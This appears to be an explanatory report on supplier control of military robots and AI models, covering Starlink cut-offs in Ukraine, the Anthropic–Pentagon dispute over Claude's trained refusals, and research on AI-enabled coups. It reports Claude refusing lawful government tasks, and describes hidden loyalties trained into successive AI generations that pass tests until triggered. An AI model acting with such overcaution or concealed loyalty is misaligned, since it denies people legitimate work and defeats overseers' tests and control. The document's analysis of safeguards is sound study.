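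SpaceX did not say what was inaccurate about this report. The evidence is fairly strong because people who knew of the order and people who lost their connections near the front described the same event. But the sources are anonymous, and Reuters could not establish why Musk gave the order or how long the outage lasted. The three people believed he feared that Russia would respond to Ukrainian advances with nuclear weapons.

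In 2026 Ukraine itself asked for a cut-off. Russian troops had obtained Starlink terminals through other countries, registered them to front men and started mounting them on attack drones. On 27 January a Russian drone reportedly steered through Starlink hit a passenger train and killed six people, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026). Within days, SpaceX was disconnecting any terminal in Ukraine that moved faster than a set limit, reported as 72 or 90 km/h. Ukraine's government then set up a "white list" of approved terminals, and SpaceX blocked the rest.

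Origo's *Mindkét oldalon leállt a Starlink a fronton* (2026) reported that some Ukrainian soldiers lost their connections too. The Russians seem to have suffered much more. A source in Ukraine's General Staff told Interfax-Ukraine that Russian units were having trouble with command and making fewer assaults. Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week. The timing suggests that the cut-off helped Ukraine advance, but doesn't show how much. By September, Russia was steering drones over Kyiv with mesh radios instead.

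### The speed limit on Starshield

SpaceX soon lifted the speed limit for Ukrainian terminals with Starshield, its more expensive military subscription. Ukraine's Starshield terminals use the same satellites and receivers as ordinary Starlink, but the Pentagon buys the service. Ukrainian units moved their fast drones onto Starshield, including interceptors, which chase Russian drones, and strike drones that hit supply lines far behind the front.

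On the night of 14 October 2026, the Starshield terminals on Ukrainian drones began losing their connections. Drones worth millions of dollars drifted until they crashed. One unit first blamed the weather, but soldiers later found that the network was dropping any terminal moving faster than about 160 km/h. Ukraine's defence ministry announced on 24 October that full speed was back, but by about 10 November the limit had returned over Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. In early December Ukraine's foreign minister said that speed limits remained, according to Fakti.bg's *Starlink issue in Ukraine*.

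Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times). The Wall Street Journal's sources said Musk gave it. Some officials thought he had acted alone, while one person said he had first spoken to President Trump (*Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*, Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times). The Reuters and Journal accounts could both be partly true if somebody in the White House wanted the limit and Musk told his company to impose it.

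The public statements are hard to reconcile. Musk said the US military and the president decide on any Starshield limits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the decision was Musk's, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon had issued no directive. SpaceX told Ukraine that it had a technical problem, but that is hard to believe because the limit later followed the line of Russian occupation. Whoever gave the order, SpaceX almost certainly carried it out, because it runs the network.

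Musk also accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms by using the civilian service for lethal attacks. But according to the Economist article, Ukrainian units reported each terminal they lost in a strike and SpaceX renewed the contract with a new dish, so the company knew how Ukraine was using the terminals.

The effect on air defence was smaller than first feared. Ukraine's interception rate against jet-powered drones fell from 77% to about 74% during the October restrictions, according to an Institute for the Study of War estimate in Cybernews' *Here’s how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine’s defenses* (2026). A change that small over ten days could have other causes.

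The limit affected strike drones more. It roughly halved the speed of some of the most-used models, according to Cook (2026) in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*. A drone covers 200 kilometres in about 38 minutes at 320 km/h but takes 75 minutes at 160 km/h, which gives Russian air defences twice as long to shoot it down. One analyst said the October limit shut down the whole campaign. Pilots in Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* describe a gradual loss under the November limit, in which they still hit targets but need more drones.

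### Outages that nobody ordered

The US Navy has lost control of its own robots when Starlink failed by accident. In August 2025, a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen unmanned boats drifting off California and halted a test for almost an hour, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). During tests that April, the connection had been unreliable because controlling several boats and flying drones at once used so much data. Intermittent connections also disrupted a series of tests in the weeks before the August outage, for reasons that were not immediately clear.

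An operator cannot easily tell an accidental outage from a deliberate one, because the screen goes blank in both cases. During the Kherson outage, soldiers didn't know whether the cause was a fault, sabotage or something else. A supplier that cuts the connection to pressure an army can therefore blame a technical problem, and an army may suspect its supplier of hostility when the network has simply failed.

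### What a robot does when the link fails

Designers usually program a robot that loses its link to stop, return to a safe place or continue its mission.

| Response | Ground robot | Drone boat | Winged drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Parks, perhaps where the enemy can take it | Drifts with the wind and current | Cannot stop in the air, so it must circle or come down |
| Return | Needs a clear route and a way of knowing its position | The same | May bring a live warhead back to its own side |
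| Continue | Follows its last orders, even if the situation has changed | The same | May hit a target after its operator has tried to call it off |

Cutting a robot's connection makes it safe only if what it does next is safe in that place. A parked ground robot is usually harmless if its weapon also stops. A drone that keeps flying without its operator, as Russian drones now do over Kyiv, may become more dangerous.

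The manufacturer, not the satellite supplier, programs what a drone does when it loses its connection, and the owner may be able to change that response if the software allows. SpaceX can therefore end an operator's control of a drone but can't decide where the drone goes next. If Musk cut coverage to prevent an escalation, he was relying on other people's code to make the machines stop.

Designers also have to decide how long the robot should wait before it responds to a lost connection. In October 2026 one Ukrainian corps reported breaks of 10 to 20 seconds at speeds of only 110 to 120 km/h, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026). A drone that turned for home after five seconds would have abandoned its mission over a brief fault, but waiting 20 seconds at 120 km/h would have meant flying about 670 metres with nobody in control.

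### Other links, state satellites and contracts

Using several suppliers is the most direct remedy. If two independent links each failed 1% of the time, both would be down only 0.01% of the time. This calculation works for accidents but not for political decisions, because a government could order two suppliers in its own country to cut service on the same day.

Ukraine has found no full replacement for Starlink. The Israeli service HiSKY works inside Russia, where Starlink does not, and Ukrainian forces reportedly used it in a November attack on the Crimean bridge. But it needs specialists during each mission, so it suits only the most valuable missions. Europe's OneWeb has far fewer satellites than Starlink and more expensive terminals. Mesh radios require expensive equipment and can delay the video, while mobile phone networks have gaps and are easier to jam. Changing a drone's link often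 means sending the drone back to its manufacturer, so an army would have to install a backup link before it lost Starlink.

Some Ukrainian manufacturers are instead designing drones that stay under the speed limit. Ptashka Drones has unveiled a satellite-controlled strike drone with a top speed of 140 km/h, about 20 km/h below the limit. SpaceX could make that drone useless by lowering the limit again.

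State-owned satellites would remove the private supplier, but Ukraine's own network is probably years away. The European Union does not expect its IRIS² system before 2029. A state must also operate the satellites it owns to control them. Musk says the US government owns and controls Starshield, but American officials disagree about who slowed it down. Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, has said his committee cannot fund government systems that the government "will not fully control".

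The Pentagon has been considering stronger contracts for years. After the Crimean story came out, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said the military needed assurances that commercial services would be available in wartime (Defense One, 2023). The events of October 2026 were a partial test of relying on contracts. A US government source told The Economist that SpaceX restored some service only after the Pentagon sent it a notice of non-compliance, though the Wall Street Journal credits a request from Trump. If the notice worked, it took about ten days. The drones had crashed by then, and the limit returned within weeks.

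Mollman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* that Himes has threatened to restrict SpaceX's funding over what he calls a "potentially unilateral modification" of a government contract. That gives the company a reason not to act alone. The threat would do little for Ukraine if the White House wanted the limit, because SpaceX's contract with the US government protects that government. Ukraine would need its own agreement with SpaceX, with penalties that the company feared more than displeasing Washington.

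### Autonomy and the power to recall

If a robot carries out its mission without a link, a satellite supplier such as SpaceX cannot stop it by cutting the connection, and its owner cannot call it back. A drone flying alone for 38 minutes could arrive after a ceasefire had begun or after civilians had moved into the target area.

One compromise is to let the robot navigate alone but require fresh permission before it fires. As with the approval server that Winfield suggested, whoever can block the permission can prevent the attack. The owner could instead give permission in advance and set it to expire after, say, 20 minutes. During that time, the supplier could not disarm the robot, and the owner could not be sure of recalling it.

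A separate recall channel might ease the problem. Steering by video needs a fast, continuous connection, but an order to abort can be a few authenticated bytes, which a slower radio or another company's satellites could carry. The robot would turn back if it received the order and otherwise continue. SpaceX then couldn't stop the mission by cutting the main link, and the owner could still end it unless someone jammed the second channel.

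## Anthropic, the Pentagon and restrictions built into an AI model

Claude is a language model made by the American company Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies have used it for tasks such as analysing foreign intelligence and planning. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Two courts then considered whether a supplier could disable or alter software that an armed force relied on.

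Unlike SpaceX with Starlink, Anthropic cannot remotely switch off the Claude models on Pentagon systems. An appeals court still ruled for the Pentagon, because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude before delivering it.

### From a $200 million contract to a blacklisting

The fullest public account of the dispute is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling of 27 August 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon was already using Claude Gov, a version of Claude made for national security work, when it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had not treated those limits as a security risk.

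That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other limits but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the people who wrote existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that the law already limits what soldiers may do and that a company should not add limits of its own.

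On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would otherwise blacklist the company or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

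Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so two courts heard the dispute. The military still used Anthropic's Claude models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Contract terms, trained refusals and remote access

Much of the argument was about how a supplier can control what a customer does with a model. The three main ways give the supplier very different amounts of power after delivery.

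| Form of control | How it works | What Anthropic can do while the Pentagon is running the model | What the Pentagon can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The customer promises not to use the model for certain tasks | Complain, go to court or end the contract | Renegotiate, change supplier or break the promise |
| Trained refusals | Training makes the model decline certain requests | Nothing, until the Pentagon accepts a new model | Test for refusals, reject the model or ask for a different version |
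| Remote access | The supplier connects to the running model to change it or switch it off | Nothing, because it has no such access | Keep the model on computers that the supplier cannot reach |

Lin's ruling calls the ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude.

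One incident shows how little a supplier in this position knows. An Anthropic executive asked a military software company about Claude's use in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article from a conservative outlet, says media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Pentagon officials took the question as a sign that they might not be able to rely on Claude. According to Lin, it is unclear from the record what worried the executive. Lin also says that Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation and that Amodei later told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

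Trained refusals differ from contract restrictions because the model itself declines the task, even if the contract allows it. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the appeals court's record also describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence.

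None of these examples involved autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. They look more like excessive caution about subjects that resemble harmful ones. But the result for a commander is much the same, because the model has refused lawful work and the commander may not have expected it to.

A supplier also can't rely on training to enforce a ban. Sun and colleagues found that a model that refuses a request in a chat window may not refuse it when controlling a robot.

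As a further safeguard, the commercial version of Claude has separate software that monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited form of this software, which gives each request a risk score but cannot change what the model does. Anthropic cannot see the scores.

### The missing kill switch and the approval of new models

The Pentagon first justified the designation in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He repeated the warning in a sworn statement on 17 March, saying it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would do this if they disapproved of an operation.

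Anthropic said in a 96-page filing to the appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was running on classified networks, Newsday reported. In the California case, its employees swore that the company could not log in to a deployed model, change it, shut it down or read the military's requests.

These statements came from people who worked for one side, but the government had strong reason to rebut them and offered no evidence against them. In his next statement, on 24 March, Michael no longer mentioned interference during an operation. The government later told Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Taken together, this makes it very likely that Anthropic has no remote switch on those systems.

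Someone other than Anthropic may have an off switch for Claude. The Pentagon gets Claude through contractors and cloud companies, and whoever runs the computers can presumably switch them off. If the Pentagon used Claude through Anthropic's own service, Anthropic could cut off access itself. In June 2026 it did so for two newly released models after the US government imposed export controls on them, as Masnick recounts on the technology blog Techdirt. A robot that depended on a model in its supplier's cloud would be about as exposed to a shutoff as a drone steered through Starlink.

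The Pentagon's remaining worry was about updates. Anthropic updates Claude by training a new model that completely replaces the old one, not by patching the running model as a company patches ordinary software. The Pentagon and the cloud companies then test the new model, partly with requests that imitate real work, and the Pentagon decides whether to use it. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. An army that dislikes a new version can keep the old one, just as the owner of an altered DJI drone can refuse DJI's updates.

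Testing can still miss a restriction. If a new model wrongly refuses one in every 1,000 mission requests and the Pentagon tries 1,000 typical requests, the chance of seeing no refusals is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 5,000 requests, the chance falls to about 0.7%. These figures assume that refusals are random. If Anthropic had secretly trained the model to refuse only in one rare situation, which is what the government said it feared, testers would have to think of that situation themselves to find the restriction.

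Code signing would not help here, because the restriction would already be in the model when Anthropic signed it. The government had no evidence that Anthropic had hidden a refusal in this way. It also conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin's case concerned Section 3252, a law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add functions to or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read it as a law against hidden acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in a contract negotiation, and she did not think being stubborn made a supplier an adversary.

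She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it in public. Her evidence included the wording and timing of the announcements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and he had announced the result before the formal justification came. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here." A week earlier, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Lin thought both actions were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

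The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law and its own rules require. It gave Anthropic no chance to answer before acting, and it did not explain why milder measures would not work. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with the company.

Lin struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

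Her ruling is strongest on remote access, where the government had largely abandoned its original case. It is less reassuring about later models. She relied on the Pentagon's own tests to catch any unwanted change, noting that the government had produced no evidence that they were inadequate. That was enough to decide the case, but nobody has shown that such tests would reliably find a restriction that a supplier wanted to hide.

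### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

The second designation relied on Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chains for government technology. Challenges to designations under that section go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the DC Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

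The two laws look alike, but their differences decided the outcome. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* compares them in detail.

| | Section 3252 (Lin) | Section 4713 (DC Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" |
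| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the majority |
| Result for the designation | Struck down | Upheld |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean roughly arrange or control. Anthropic controls how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks, so Katsas called manipulation a "certainty", not just a risk, RedState reports. The law also covers a supplier that denies the government use of a function, and the majority thought a refusal could do this, according to 24 Канал's *Суд разрешил Пентагону заблокировать Anthropic из-за ограничений Claude*, which relays an Ars Technica report.

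Even without a remote switch, the model can decline a task in the middle of an operation, without Anthropic's staff knowing, if Anthropic has already trained the refusal into it. Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority was worried about this kind of error, whereas Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, wanted an armed robot to err only by not firing.

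The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" and "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It rejected the free-speech claim because it believed the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views. It also found that the Pentagon had given the company prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision.

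Lin wrote that Anthropic could not technically enforce its contract limits, while Katsas wrote for the majority that the company was "willing and able" to enforce them through training. Although these claims seem to conflict, Lin and Katsas were probably describing different points in time. Anthropic cannot add a refusal to a model that the Pentagon is already running, but it could train one into the next model.

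Katsas had made this point at the hearing in May, saying it did not matter whether the court considered the current model or the next one because AI would be "totally different" in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Pentagon can refuse a new model, but if it keeps doing so, it will soon be using an outdated one. Foreign owners of the F-35 face a slower version of the same problem when they depend on American updates.

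This is a good argument that the Pentagon had reason to worry, but a weaker one for blacklisting Anthropic. The department could have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The government told Lin that if it only stopped buying Claude, the model would remain in its contractors' products. She replied that Michael had not raised this problem in his memo and that ordinary purchasing rules seemed able to deal with it.

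The majority's reading of "manipulate" could also cover many other restrictions built into products. Milrem's lock on the THeMIS robot's motor computer controls how the product works, and so did DJI's no-fly zones. Section 4713 also requires the Pentagon to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But these conditions may not protect a supplier much if courts usually accept the Pentagon's findings.

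### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". At the hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

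Her objection is about what the law covers, so someone could agree with her and still think the Pentagon should avoid a model that refuses lawful tasks. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, takes the opposite side. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if the supplier has no wish to sabotage anything. The Starlink cut-offs support that claim, whether or not the 2018 law was meant to cover that risk.

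On 13 October Anthropic asked the full DC Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

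For now both rulings stand. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the department, but other agencies and companies may use Claude. The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He said the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. But RedState's account of the case says Anthropic had allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development. Michael may have been thinking of the stricter terms for ordinary customers. When asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for "war activities".

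### The terms that rival companies accepted

An owner that dislikes one model's refusals can buy another model. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. On 9 January, he had already ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". Any company that has signed a new contract under that order has presumably accepted the term Anthropic refused, unless it negotiated an exception.

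OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A few days later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees at a staff meeting about military operations, "You don't get to weigh in on that." Beadon, Moody and colleagues quote the remark on Techdirt from a partial transcript that CNBC reviewed. The remark suggests that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's main demand, that the government alone should decide how to use the model in an operation.

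OpenAI may still have kept some technical limits. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just replaced his company, so his opinion is weak evidence. If the layer can block requests, OpenAI still has some control through software, even though it gave up control through the contract.

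Under an "any lawful use" clause, the customer may ask for anything lawful, but the model may still refuse, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests too. The majority's reasoning about Claude seems to apply to those refusals, though the Pentagon has less reason to expect a dispute with a supplier that has agreed to its terms. The government's lawyers accepted that a contract would not remove the danger entirely. They told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights" (DoW is the Department of War, the Pentagon's new name for itself).

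Changing supplier also takes time. Hegseth allowed six months for removing Claude, and contractors had built it into their own products. An army could prepare by designing its systems to work with more than one model, as the US Air Force is doing with the mission software for its new combat drones. A second model would also help if the first refused a task or broke down, though it would help less if every leading company had trained its models to refuse the same things.

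### Asking for a different version or retraining the model

Sometimes the supplier will remove a refusal if the customer asks. Claude Gov exists partly because the commercial model was too restrictive for national security work. Asking the supplier is the easiest solution when the refusal is a mistake, because both sides want to fix it, but it fails when the supplier objects to the task itself.

At a meeting in December 2025, according to Michael, Anthropic offered a compromise that would let the Pentagon phone the company to ask for an exception to one of its two limits. Michael took this as a demand for "an approval role" in military decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any such role beyond its usage limits. Even so, a commander would have good reason to reject the arrangement, because an urgent operation would depend on an outside party answering in time. The server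 that Winfield once proposed for approving a robot's ethics would have the same problem.

A government can also try to force the supplier, as Hegseth threatened to do under the Defense Production Act. He never did, so no court has decided whether that law could make a company train a model to do something it now refuses. Even a successful order might produce poor work, because the army would be relying on unwilling engineers for a model it could not fully check.

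The alternative is to negotiate the necessary rights before depending on the product. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the Pentagon had published a coherent strategy for acquiring rights in military AI systems, then undermined it by threatening and punishing Anthropic. Israel negotiated the right to install its own software on its F-35s, and an AI customer could similarly ask for the right to retrain a model.

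Even with a copy of a model's weights, an owner may be unable to retrain it because the licence forbids changes or the files are protected. An owner could avoid both problems by choosing an open-weight model, which its developer has released for others to download and modify. Researchers have found that further training can weaken or remove a model's safeguards, though reversing a trained refusal takes more than the one-line code change that Vanderelst and Winfield used to reverse their robot's ethics.

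An army that retrained a model would no longer need the supplier's consent, but it would need its own specialists to do and check the work for each new model. It would also have shown that anyone else with a copy of the weights, including an enemy who captured a machine carrying them, might be able to do the same.

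## Proposals to stop commanders and insiders from turning robots to their own use

An army that can change its robots' software without a supplier's consent still has to trust the people who make the changes and give the orders. Encryption and code signing can keep outsiders from taking control of a robot, but they don't stop a general with valid credentials or an engineer with the signing key from misusing it.

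Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe an extreme version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy.

### How robots could replace soldiers' consent

To stage a coup today, plotters have to persuade some soldiers to take part and others to stand aside. In mature democracies soldiers rarely agree, partly because they expect their fellow soldiers to stay loyal. Robots that obey one person would remove this obstacle, and Davidson and colleagues describe several ways someone could gain control of enough robots for a coup.

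A leader could turn military robots to personal use by openly requiring their loyalty. Suppose a war is looming and the head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that new combat robots obey presidential orders. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, but don't specify which takes priority. Some robots then carry out an illegal order, although nobody has hacked them or hidden anything.

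An executive at an AI company could order the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, until it reached robots that an army bought. The robots would pass their tests and obey their officers until the executive told them to do otherwise. The paper concedes that this would have been very difficult to do unnoticed in 2025, because it took a lot of technical work and the resulting deception was easy to discover.

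Someone with much better hacking tools than anyone else could also break into many robots at once, disable some and use the rest. In the paper's example, the hacker is a president who shares the best tools with only a few officials. The paper also considers a leader who secretly builds a private robot force, which safeguards on the army's own robots would not prevent.

### How much automation a coup would need

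The argument assumes that armies have widely deployed robots that can fully replace soldiers, which today's drones are far from doing. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a typical Russian or Ukrainian strike needs three to six people for each small attack drone, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. A force of 1,000 such drones would need 3,000 to 6,000 people, any of whom could refuse or raise the alarm. If better software let one person direct 20 drones, the same force would need only 50 people.

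CSIS reports that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself, which is inconsistent with its later report that Russia is already using fully autonomous systems. It also argues that the software directing a drone force matters more than the individual drones. Ukraine's Delta system already connects about 400 types of drone, and later systems may choose targets and assign weapons to them. Anyone who controlled such software might be able to direct thousands of machines without going through each crew.

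The US armed forces are moving toward greater use of autonomous systems. Pentagon targeting guidance revised in April 2026 says future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Pentagon responded that a human is always involved in critical decisions. In September it announced a single command, under a four-star officer, to build and provide autonomous systems across the services, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports. That officer would not necessarily command all the robots in a war.

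Davidson and colleagues think a coup could become possible before a whole army is automated. They point out that plotters have succeeded with a few battalions, units of several hundred soldiers each, when they could keep other forces from intervening. Plotters often do this by making it seem that they have already won. Someone who had hacked the army's communications could create that impression with false messages.

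This history supports the claim that a small force can be enough, but it may not carry over to robots. Soldiers may stand aside because they sympathise with the plotters or don't want to shoot their comrades. They would probably be less reluctant to shoot at machines.

### Rival forces, maintenance crews and off switches

A leader with a loyal robot force would still face soldiers, police and robots under other people's control. These rivals are a strong safeguard if they can communicate and agree on who the lawful government is, but a much weaker one if the plotters have cut their communications or if each unit is waiting for another to act.

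Maintenance crews could also refuse to help, since robots need fuel or charged batteries, ammunition and repairs. Refusing would work best before a coup, when crews could decline to load live weapons for a move on the capital, or later, when the occupying robots began to break down. Crews would have less influence in the first few hours, which might decide the outcome. Davidson and colleagues expect robots eventually to do physical work too. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that this could fall below $1. If robots repaired and armed one another, the crews would no longer be a safeguard.

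The paper also recommends a remote off switch that people control and that does not depend on the robot's neural network behaving correctly, so it should work even if training has given the robot a hidden loyalty. But if only the head of state holds the switch, it won't stop a coup by the head of state. Giving it to a court or parliament would help, unless the plotters jammed the signal or removed the switch in an earlier software update.

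An off switch could even help a coup. If plotters control 200 robots out of 1,000, they need the other 800 only to stop working, not to change sides. A switch that can disable the whole force would be one of the first things they would try to capture.

### What stronger AI hacking changes

In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks and could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Stronger models have been developed since then.

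This makes a coup by hacking more plausible, because a few people with such a model can do work that once took a team of experts. The danger is greatest when one group has much better tools than everyone else, because defenders with similar models could find and fix the flaws first.

Anthropic gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, early access to Mythos to strengthen their defences. An army would want the same head start for its robots. But a private company decides who gets to prepare, and plotters could pressure that company or recruit someone inside it.

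Better hacking tools are less useful to an insider who already holds valid keys, but the insider could still use AI to write a harmful code change that looks innocent. Reviewers could also use AI to look for such changes.

### Refusals, shared approval, audits and logs

Davidson and colleagues propose overlapping safeguards, because each restrains different people. The same approach would suit less dramatic abuses, such as an officer ordering robots to attack a personal enemy.

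| Safeguard | Whom it restrains | Who could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Robots refuse unlawful orders | Commanders, including the head of state | Anyone who can retrain the robots or deceive them about the facts |
| Several people approve major orders | A commander acting alone | A leader who chooses the approvers |
| Several people approve code changes | Engineers and anyone putting pressure on them | Reviewers who collude, or whoever controls the list of reviewers |
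| Independent audits | Manufacturers and AI companies | A developer with better AI than the auditors, or a government that keeps them out |
| Several suppliers | Any one manufacturer or AI company | A commander with authority over all the robots |
| Logs that no commander can erase | Anyone who fears later punishment | A plotter who expects to win, or someone who can stop the robot from recording |

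A robot that refuses unlawful orders would come closest to replacing a soldier's conscience. Arkin's ethical governor applied this idea to individual attacks, but it is harder to apply to a coup. In a constitutional crisis, the president and parliament may each say that the other is breaking the law. If the robots always deferred to a court, the judges could use them to take power. Davidson and colleagues suggest testing robots on a huge range of such cases before deployment. They also raise the possibility of a simpler rule, that autonomous weapons may never fire on the country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising. A robot could still break that rule if it had wrong information about its location or people's identities.

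Refusals also face political resistance. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). A year earlier, Davidson and colleagues had recommended putting limits in such contracts because a government could not change the terms alone. But a government can refuse to do business with companies that insist on limits, as the memorandum shows. An army could still ask for robots that refuse illegal orders, but its leaders could later drop the requirement.

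Control of orders could be shared in two ways. Each junior officer could command a small group of robots, so a general would have to go through many people to use them all. Alternatively, an order to a large group of robots could require approval from several senior people, and perhaps a court could veto it.

Requiring more approvers makes the robots harder to misuse but easier to disable. If all five members of a group must agree, a plotter needs all five, but the enemy can paralyse the robots by killing or cutting off one approver. If any three are enough, the robots still work when two approvers are missing, but a plotter needs only three. Neither arrangement helps much if one leader can replace all five approvers.

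Requiring approval for code changes protects against someone who tries to alter the robot instead of ordering it to misbehave. Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing development among separate teams and having several people review all the code. They also suggest calculating a digital fingerprint, a short value derived from the contents of a finished AI model, and storing copies in several places. Like a code signature, this would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty already trained into the model.

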